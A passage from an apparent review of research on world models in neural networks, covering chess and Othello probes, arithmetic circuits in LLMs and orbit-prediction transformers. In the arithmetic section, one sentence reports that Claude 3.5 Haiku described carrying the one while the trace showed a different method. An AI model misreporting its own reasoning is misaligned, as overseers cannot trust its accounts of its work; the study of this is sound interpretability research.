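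Random openings can also change the standard of play a network predicts. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) found that a network trained on human games scored 69.6% against Stockfish's weakest setting from the normal starting position, but 16.7% after 20 random moves. Adding a direction associated with skilled players to its activations raised the second score to 43.2%. Apparently, the random moves had led the network to predict the moves of weaker players. Weak players still make legal moves, so this does not directly explain illegal ones, but weaker play would prolong games and give an opponent more chances to find errors.

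### The board at the last layer

If the networks choose moves from an internal board, an opponent that garbles the board should cause illegal moves. The opponent that targets the probe did worsen the probe's readings, but it was a poor attacker. It beat the next-token network trained on 10 million random games 54.1% of the time, while random moves beat it 67.3% of the time. Among the 12 networks with the most training data, at most 19.3% of the illegal moves this opponent provoked would have been legal on the board the probe read, so most were illegal on that board too.

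Balogh and Jelasity also compared the gradients of two errors, one in predicting moves and the other in reading the board. Each gradient shows how a small change in the last layer's activations would affect that error. The gradients were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine between 0 and 0.034. Similarly, joint training made the probe nearly perfect on the larger datasets without making the networks sounder. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board their probes read has little causal effect on the predicted move in most of the networks.

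The networks' errors were seldom limited to moving a piece that wasn't there. Two of the most common errors were moving a piece that had no legal move, for instance because it could not block a check, and breaking a more complicated rule, such as by jumping over a piece. The oracle provoked such errors especially often. They can occur when a network tracks the board incorrectly, but also when it tracks the board correctly and applies faulty rules. In the taxi network, by contrast, just over half of the illegal moves followed a clear misreading of the position.

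### Editing the board in the middle layers

Karvonen reached nearly the opposite conclusion by editing the networks' internal representation of the board. He trained networks with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games written in ordinary chess notation. Linear probes identified the contents of a square with up to 99.1% accuracy in the smaller network and 99.6% in the larger, compared with about 75% in untrained networks.

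In 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. The notation still implied that the piece was there. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without the piece from about 41% to 90.4% for the smaller network and 92.0% for the larger.

Most of that gain could come from suppressing moves by the deleted piece, which doesn't require a coherent board. But after the edit, only 85.4% of the larger network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% (92.0 − 85.4) were legal only if the piece was gone, such as moving a queen onto its square. The network had treated that square as empty. The edit also blurred the positions of other pieces.

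Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the smaller network.

| Layer edited | Moves legal on the edited board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

The edit has almost no effect at the last layer, where the rate of 42.5% is close to the rate with no edit. Balogh and Jelasity placed their probes at this layer. By then a network has little left to compute except the next token, so it may already have used its representation of the board. The same pattern appears for Othello in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, where edits to the last two of eight layers had no effect on the next move, although probes read 99.5% of squares correctly there.

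The two chess studies also differ in notation and network size, but these differences seem less important. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) used a 12-layer GPT-2 and almost the same tokens as Balogh and Jelasity. Using a probe's direction to delete a piece raised the probability the model gave to moves legal on the edited board from 41.0% to 88.8%, while random edits of equal size had almost no effect. The probes recovered the board most accurately at the seventh and eighth layers.

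The choice of layer therefore probably explains most of the disagreement over whether networks use their board representations. Editing the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's own networks would test this directly. A positive result would not account for those networks' illegal moves, because a network can use a good board representation and still apply some rules wrongly.

### What one illegal move proves

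A network is sound only if it replies legally to every valid sequence of moves, so one illegal reply makes it unsound. All 24 networks are unsound, however rare their errors are in ordinary games. This rules them out for anyone who needs a guarantee that a system will never break a rule.

A forced error says much less about how good the network's board is, because the oracle examines so many positions. Against the next-token network trained on 10 million random games, it needed an average of about 26 White turns. With roughly 30 legal moves per turn, it could choose from some 780 positions. This network's move is illegal in about 0.14% of ordinary test positions. If errors occurred independently at that rate, the chance of finding at least one would be

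1 − 0.9986⁷⁸⁰ ≈ 0.67.

A network with rare, scattered errors would thus lose to such an opponent in about two thirds of games. The actual rate of 97.2% suggests that the errors are not purely scattered. The oracle also succeeded 95.8% of the time when the network sampled from its four most probable tokens instead of always taking the top one. Balogh and Jelasity read this as evidence that the network handles whole regions of the game badly.

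A board representation with such gaps can still be usable, as Karvonen's edits and the thousands of legal moves in test games indicate. The theorem of Richens and colleagues allows some regret, so unsoundness alone does not exclude a network from it. None of the tests gave these networks varied goals to reach, so the results don't show whether they meet the theorem's condition.

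## Arithmetic: correct sums from many partial rules

Othello-GPT's narrow rules together produce a representation of the board that a probe can read. General-purpose language models also seem to do arithmetic with narrow rules, but arithmetic has no equivalent of the board. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two sizes of Llama 3 and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that the models combine many rules rather than following a general algorithm or recalling memorized answers. Each rule applies to some problems and pushes the model slightly towards the right answer.

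The problems had the form "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300. Each number and each answer was a single token, so the models had to produce the whole answer in one step. The models had no extra training in arithmetic.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
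| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

Pythia and GPT-J did well only at division, where half of the answers round down to 0. The evidence that a model can do arithmetic accurately with narrow rules therefore comes mainly from Llama 3.

### Finding the neurons that matter

Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to measure how much each component of the network contributes to an answer. They ran the model on 226 − 68 and on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17. They then ran the first problem again, replacing one component's output with its output from the second. If this moves the model away from 158 and towards 38, the component matters. Let r be the original answer, r′ the other answer, P the model's probabilities without the replacement and P* those with it. The effect is

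E = ½ [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ].

Suppose the replacement triples the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and halves that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. The two terms are 2 and 1, so the effect is 1.5.

Researchers call the set of components with the largest effects a circuit. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs, which contain each layer's neurons, work out the answer. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only from layer 16 onwards.

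To check the circuit, the team replaced everything outside it with average activations. Let N be the score the model gives the right answer, divided by its highest score for any token. The circuit's faithfulness is

F = (N(circuit) − N(nothing)) / (N(whole model) − N(nothing)),

where "nothing" means that every component has its average activation. The circuit reached 0.96. This doesn't mean that it answers 96% of problems correctly, because F measures scores, and only on problems the whole model gets right.

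Patching individual neurons narrowed the circuit further. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep its faithfulness high, for a total of 3,200 neurons per operator across 16 layers.

### How the rules reach 158

The team plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and compared the plots with a list of possible rules. The rules concern the range a number falls in, its remainder after division, or its pattern of digits. A neuron matched a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most. Of the top neurons, 91% matched at least one rule. That figure depends on the 60% threshold, which the team set by estimating false matches by hand.

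One of the rules below comes from a real neuron in Llama 3 8B, which responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. The other three rules illustrate the types the team found.

| Rule about the answer | Why it fires for 226 − 68 | Numbers that fit all rules so far |
|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | The difference is roughly 160 | 31 numbers |
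| Even | Both numbers are even | 16 numbers |
| Remainder 3 after division by 5 | The remainders are 1 and 3, and 1 − 3 = −2, which is equivalent to 3 | 158, 168, 178 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 12 − 6 − 1 = 5, after borrowing | 158 |

The model adds up votes instead of eliminating candidates. If each rule gives one vote, 158 gets four, 168 and 258 get three each, and 157 gets two. With so few rules, one failure can matter. If the "even" rule did not fire, 158 would tie with 153. A model with many overlapping rules can tolerate more failures. Other neurons respond to a property of only one of the two numbers, such as 226 being even, and pass this information to later layers.

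### Ablations, errors and training

When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less. They also chose neurons separately for each problem, and switching off neurons whose rules applied to the problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number whose rules did not. The rules therefore predict well which neurons a given problem depends on.

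The team's explanation of the model's errors is weaker. They compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 it got wrong. The failed problems had more applicable neurons, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. However, those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. This finding nearly restates that the model got the problems wrong, and it doesn't explain why the support was too weak.

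In copies of Pythia saved throughout training, the final set of rules emerged gradually from update 23,000 to update 143,000. At each stage, neurons that kept their rules until the end supplied an average of 79% of the rules' contribution. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage, so the team found no sign of an earlier, different method. But Pythia never became good at this arithmetic, so these results may not apply to Llama 3.

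### Fourier features

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe the same kind of computation in terms of waves in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They trained GPT-2-XL further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.74% of new sums correctly. Each layer's output raises or lowers the score of every possible answer from 0 to 520. A Fourier transform rewrites these scores as a sum of waves with periods of 520/k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

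Long waves raise the scores of numbers of about the right size, while short ones raise the scores of numbers with the right remainder. For 15 + 93, one layer raised the scores of all even numbers. Summing just the five strongest waves in the final scores produced a peak at 108, the correct answer.

The team then removed either the long or the short waves, divided at a period of about 10. The table shows the accuracy after each removal.

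| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit this account. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model was typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, it was wrong by less than 6.

The waves come from pretraining on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on sums alone, it had no such waves and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached only 54%, but it reached 100% when it started with a pretrained model's representations of the number tokens.

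### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly. The activations for a number a closely fit

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where C is a matrix that places these nine quantities in the network's activations. The first quantity increases steadily with a, and each pair of waves traces a circle.

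Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles, a method researchers call the Clock algorithm. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°. The position at 180° is 5, the last digit of 15. The other circles and the line supply the rest of the answer.

In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the representation by patching the fitted helix into a run with the wrong first number. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for patching in the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial fit.

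They could not determine how the MLPs combine the two helices. The identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y would be enough, but they could not isolate this calculation in the network. The helix for a + b had less influence in Llama 3.1 than in the other models, although Llama was the most accurate.

### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute for the network whose features are easier to interpret, and traced how those features influence one another. On one path, "about 36 plus about 60" leads to "about 92". On a parallel path, last digits of 6 and 9 lead to an answer ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5, so the estimate does not have to be exact.

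Suppressing the feature for the 6 changed the answer to 98, which still has the correct tens digit. Suppressing the feature for the 9 changed it to 91, which has no obvious explanation. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school, but the trace did not show that method.

The feature for 6 + 9 was also active outside written sums. It helped the model predict 1995 (1959 + 36) as the year of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

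Such intermediate features are necessary because an ordinary neuron can't detect a sum in one step. Suppose a neuron receives u(a) from the first number and v(b) from the second, and fires if the total is positive. Then

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)].

If the neuron fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

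### One mechanism at several levels

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into evidence for algorithms and evidence for heuristics. The mathematics of the two is closer than this suggests, because a remainder rule is itself a sum of waves. For whole numbers n, the expression

(1/5) · [1 + 2cos(2π(n − 3)/5) + 2cos(4π(n − 3)/5)]

equals 1 if n leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 5, as 158 does, and 0 otherwise. Its waves have periods of 5 and 2.5, and both stand out in GPT-2-XL. Range rules correspond mainly to long waves. Claude's two paths have the same division between size and remainder.

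*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence connecting the accounts. It identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The neurons in each group together compute the sum's position on one circle. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that layer, leaving only these 28 on, reduced it only to 86%.

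The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the team copied the relevant activations into an ordinary addition problem, the model's answer became 14 or sometimes 114. For questions the model got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the copied activations still gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. Many errors therefore arise when the model converts the sum back into a month.

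This circuit is more general than a set of unrelated rules, but it is less reliable than *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) suggests in calling it a general and reliable algorithm. The model answered only 82% of month questions correctly when the interval was at most a year, and the 28 neurons alone did worst when both numbers in a sum were large.

Zhou and colleagues attribute remainders mainly to attention, while the later studies find that MLPs compute them. The findings may differ because the studies examined different models, or because late attention heads pass on remainders that MLPs have already computed. Some of Claude's features, such as those for sums that begin with 95, do not fit a description in terms of waves. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) allows that heuristics and exact computation may coexist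 in one model.

The accounts therefore mostly describe one kind of mechanism at different levels, at least for short additions. Nikankin and colleagues' claim that there is no algorithm goes further than their evidence, because the rules they found in individual neurons could still have a simple description when taken together, as in Othello. Multiplication and division have no comparable account. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix explained integer division and multiplication by 1.5 less well than a generic statistical summary of the activations.

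### Networks that learn one procedure

Small networks trained only on modular addition come to use one procedure. In addition modulo 113, numbers wrap around after 112, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how such a network goes from storing separate examples to a rule that also covers sums absent from its training. It scores each possible answer c roughly as

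score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(55 + 71 − c)/113),

where the sum runs over a few frequencies k. Every term has its maximum at c = 13. For k = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right one. For k = 30, it scores about −0.10, so adding higher frequencies makes the peak sharper.

Each frequency contributes a vote here too, but unlike a bag of unrelated rules, one formula generates all the votes and applies equally to every pair of numbers. The procedure can also extend beyond constants. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small transformer used the same circuit to add constants and to add variables with assigned values.

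Narrow training does not always produce the same procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some small networks use a different one, called the Pizza algorithm. For ordinary addition, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, determines whether networks trained from scratch develop wave-like representations. When each number was a single token, the outcome depended on the optimizer, the method for adjusting the parameters.

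### Longer numbers and newer models

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) went well beyond numbers up to 300, testing models from 2025 on sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits each. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code. Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

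In the first kind of error, the model shifts one number by a few places before adding. GPT-5, whose tokens contain up to three digits, did better when a number's length was a multiple of three. In the second kind, the model carries incorrectly when a column adds up to 9 or 10, such as by answering 20 for 11 + 19. These errors looked largely independent. If each column that adds up to 9 or 10 fails independently with probability p, a sum with n such columns is right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 20, this is about 82%.

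Newer models have surpassed some of the earlier results. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right. Multiplication is a different task, so this result does not show how well newer models add 100-digit numbers.

Transformers can add exactly. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add multi-digit numbers and verified its whole algorithm, including rare cases. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote extra neurons and attention heads directly into two small Qwen models. The modified models made no errors on test sums of up to 30 digits. A version lightly fine-tuned on the same practice material lost accuracy as the numbers grew.

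Fine-tuning can also leave a network with only part of what it needs. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026) found the last digits of both numbers being added in the activations of a Llama 3.2 1B model fine-tuned on arithmetic, but almost no trace of the last digit of their sum.

### World models without an environment

"World model" has no obvious meaning for a sum like 226 − 68. The model receives the whole problem at once, so it has no history to track or hidden state to infer. If we call 226 a state and "subtract 68" an action that leads to 158, then the transition function is arithmetic itself, and a model of that function would be little more than the ability to give correct answers.

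Long addition fits the term better. A person working from right to left only has to remember whether to carry a 1. This makes addition an automaton with two states, "carry" and "no carry", that updates its state at each column of digits. The borderline errors that Bie and colleagues found are mistakes about this state, although language models write their answers from left to right and so have to anticipate the carry.

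Neither version tests the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because a language model that answers single sums does not pursue varied goals in an environment. Its heuristics bear only on the broader idea that wide competence requires general structure. Llama 3's partial rules were enough to add short numbers, but exact addition at every length would require a procedure that handles any chain of carries.

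## Planetary orbits: accurate predictions without Newton's force law

Unlike a sum, a planet's orbit involves a state that changes over time, and physicists have known the law governing that change since the seventeenth century. Astronomers could predict orbits before they knew that law. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a force of gravity that also explains falling objects and the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits had also learned Newton's law, and concluded that it had not. Later studies suggest that such a network may have a different but coherent model, or that the test destroys the information it is meant to find.

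### The orbit network

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded the coordinates of the star and planets every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun. Each bin is a token and covers about 0.014 AU. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

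The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on systems outside its training data. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

In Newton's account, the state of a star and planet consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. The force between them is

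F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. The force on the planet points towards the star and determines how its velocity changes. A network could predict these orbits without computing any forces, however. The simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another, so every planet followed an exact ellipse, and nothing in the training data required more than Kepler's geometry.

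### The inductive bias probe

A learner that sees only a few examples of a function has to guess the rest, and its inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to guess. By the no-free-lunch theorem, all learners do equally well on average if every function is equally possible, so a learner that does better on some functions must do worse on others. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network with a model of some world should favour functions of that world's state. Their inductive bias probe measures this by fine-tuning the network (training it further) on a new task. When the world has a finite number of states, the probe works as follows.

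1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Choose 100 sequences and label each one according to the state it leads to.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on these examples.
4. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
5. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

The examples may leave the labels of some states open, so a single prediction can't always be marked right or wrong. The probe therefore compares predictions for pairs of sequences. Let φ(x) be the state that sequence x leads to, and m(x) the prediction of a fine-tuned copy. Over all copies and pairs,

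R-IB = P[ m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − P[ m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ].

R-IB is the inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB is the inductive bias towards distinguishing state. Four fine-tuned copies of the model could make these predictions for four histories on the four-intersection street, two ending at B and two at C.

| Copy | "East" (B) | "East, East, West" (B) | "East, East" (C) | "East, East, East, West" (C) |
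|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each copy gives two comparisons between histories with the same state. The predictions agree in six of the eight, so R-IB is 0.75. Each copy also gives four comparisons between histories with different states. The predictions agree in eight of these 16, so D-IB is 0.5. A perfect learner would also have an average D-IB of 0.5, because random labels give B and C the same value half the time. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both metrics are necessary because a network that always predicted 0 would treat histories with the same state identically but would fail to distinguish different states.

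R-IB and D-IB resemble the compression and distinction scores from the taxi study, but they describe how a trained network learns something new rather than what it already outputs.

### The probe applied to orbits

Two orbits are almost never in exactly the same state, so the orbit version of the probe measures similarity instead. For each pair of inputs, Vafa and colleagues calculated

I(x, x′) = − average over all copies of [m(x) − m(x′)]².

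A value near zero means the copies consistently gave the two inputs similar outputs. The researchers calculated the same quantity for an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state. They grouped the pairs by the oracle's value and plotted the network's average value for each group. If the network extrapolated like the oracle, the points would lie on the diagonal.

The researchers made 100 datasets, each with 100 labelled examples. Each label was a weighted sum of six numbers that describe the state. For each dataset, they drew 50 random sets of weights and used the set that best preserved the distances between states.

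The network's points lay far from the diagonal. Its copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for nearly identical ones. The result was still poor when the team made constant quantities such as the masses easier to infer, by training a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and labelling two points on every test orbit.

### Five laws of gravity

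In a second test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit network to predict the force vectors on the eight planets of our solar system, labelling 1% of the positions with the true force. Many of its predictions at the remaining positions had the wrong size or direction. An oracle that averaged the forces at the two most similar labelled states did well with the same labels.

The team then fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five random samples of the predictions.

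| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of these formulas don't include distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

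Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one population of simulated systems. A simpler explanation is that no short formula describes the network's predictions, so a search through nested sines and cosines finds a different poor fit each time.

The planet's mass is another difficulty. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same orbit around a much heavier star, so the network's input contains very little information about the planet's mass, which varied by a factor of 10,000. The oracle received the mass directly. The team partly made up for this by labelling two points in every test system. The objection doesn't apply to the force vectors of the planets in our solar system, which the team scaled to a maximum of 1 on each orbit, or to the network trained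 on bodies of similar mass, for which the search found m₁/exp(r).

The 2025 language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did mostly poorly on a smaller version of the test. For each of five systems, they received 450 positions and 10 force values and had to predict the other force values. The prompt did not identify these values as forces.

### Othello and a line of five positions

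Vafa and colleagues also applied the finite version of the probe to Othello and to a line of up to five positions, where an agent can move left or right or stay put. They tested transformers and four recurrent networks (RNNs, LSTMs, Mamba and Mamba-2). After the networks were trained on next-token prediction, their most probable move was always legal on the line and was legal 99.2% to 99.9% of the time in Othello. The table gives their probe scores.

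| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Scores on the line were higher when it had fewer positions. In Othello, a transformer without pretraining did as well as the pretrained one on R-IB and better on D-IB. Pretraining lowered D-IB in all five kinds of network. Scores also depended on the number of labelled examples used for fine-tuning. With 10 examples instead of 100, the pretrained transformer scored 0.86 on R-IB and 0.36 on D-IB, and with 500 it scored 0.58 and 0.85.

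A network could represent the board and still have a low D-IB. Two boards that differ by one disc can have completely different random labels, but a learner using a good board representation might reasonably predict similar labels for similar boards.

Pretraining did help on more natural tasks. The pretrained transformer learned to identify which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. Pretraining improved all five kinds of network on this task and on two others, in which they had to compare the number of black discs in the top and bottom halves of the board, or the number of discs each player had along its edges.

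Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores transfer better to these tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but they give only the sizes of the correlations, not their signs. Recomputing the correlations from their published scores for the ten networks gives the same sizes. However, networks with a higher combined score, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), tended to be less accurate, with correlations of about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 on the three tasks. These results don't support using the probe to predict how well a network will learn a new task.

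### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks to output the whole board. The boards often contained errors, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one, so the networks had reconstructed just enough of the board to find the legal moves.

The team then split D-IB into two scores, one for pairs of states with the same legal next moves and one for pairs with different ones. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 on the first and 0.63 on the second. On the five-position line, where the three middle positions all allow every move, the scores were 0.63 and 0.71. The first score was lower for all five kinds of network in both domains, so the networks tend to treat states alike if they allow the same next moves.

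Next-token prediction encourages this grouping because two boards with the same legal moves have the same correct next-move prediction. But the grouping is only partial, since even the lower Othello score is well above zero. It also doesn't necessarily erase the differences between states. The taxi network represented intersections with the same exits close together and still had an accurate map, and linear probes can recover nearly the whole board from Othello-GPT's activations.

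### How bins break up space

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the orbit network had failed and how to fix it. They first examined how it receives positions. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training with its own random list of numbers, called an embedding, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are next to each other.

Liu and colleagues found that the original network had learned coordinates only roughly. The best linear formula for recovering them from its embeddings had an R² of about 0.86. In the embeddings, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle, with little order inside them. The researchers argue that a network can't compute gravity without accurate distances.

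The bins were too fine for the amount of data, rather than too coarse. In small experiments on sine waves, the error of the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / T^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and T the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins made the error about 2.5 times larger, while doubling the data made it about 2.2 times smaller. Using too few bins creates a different problem, because the network can then predict positions only coarsely.

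But the embeddings are only the network's input, and later layers could correct them. A network that predicts positions with an R² above 0.9999 must handle coordinates more accurately than its embeddings alone suggest.

### Kepler's model and Newton's model

Liu and colleagues then removed the bins and trained new transformers on continuous coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had found that these worked less well than bins, probably because small errors build up when the network uses its own predictions as input, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to past positions during training made the network less sensitive to such errors. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data tested.

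These networks still did not represent forces precisely when they were given up to 100 past positions. Linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9, compared with about 0.998 for the geometry of the ellipse, including the lengths of its two axes and a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach to the star. Liu and colleagues call this a Keplerian model. It fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continues along the curve.

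They obtained a Newtonian model by limiting the network to the last two positions. For short time steps, Newton's law gives the approximation

position(t+1) ≈ 2 · position(t) − position(t−1) + Δt² · acceleration(t),

where Δt is the time step. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration bends it towards the star. In these simulations, every star had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's current position. With this restriction, the probes read the force with an R² of about 0.999, while their accuracy for the ellipse dropped to about 0.9. As the context grew from two positions to 100, the networks became steadily more Keplerian.

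The networks with longer contexts also predicted better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that an error in one position has less effect on a curve fitted to many points. Selecting networks only for accuracy would therefore have favoured the Keplerian ones.

The same restriction would probably not work on the original data, where the star's mass varied. A network can estimate a planet's velocity from two positions, but it would need at least a third to infer the planet's acceleration, and so how strongly the star pulls on it.

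### A coherent model of another kind

A network that represents orbits as Kepler's ellipses fails a test for Newton's forces, but its world model is coherent. In these simulations, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse, together with the planet's place on it and direction of travel, determines its velocity. The two descriptions therefore contain the same information, and either is enough to predict how the planet will move next.

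Vafa and colleagues say their probe doesn't depend on how a network represents the state, because it only uses whether two states are equal. This is true of the finite version, but in the orbit version the labels are weighted sums of Newton's quantities. For a learner that works with the axes of an ellipse, many of these sums would be complicated, so it would extrapolate differently from the oracle even if its own model were perfect.

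This possibility doesn't fully explain the original result. Liu and colleagues found ellipses in their own networks, which they trained on simpler data, but did not show that the network of Vafa and colleagues contains them. Their evidence also comes only from linear probes, not causal interventions.

A test could distinguish Kepler's model from Newton's by including planets that pull noticeably on one another. Their paths would no longer be exact ellipses, and curve fitting alone would become less accurate. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the force law would do better in such unfamiliar conditions, but they did not test this.

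The missing force law is also weak evidence for or against the necessity claim, because that claim is about the transition function. A network that predicts planets' next positions almost perfectly approximates much of that function through its outputs, whether or not it computes forces.

### Whether fine-tuning destroys the evidence

A network may do badly after fine-tuning because it never had the relevant information, or because fine-tuning did not use it. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning can also erase that information. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared several ways of getting the force from it. The table shows results on 50 test sets outside the training range.

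| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

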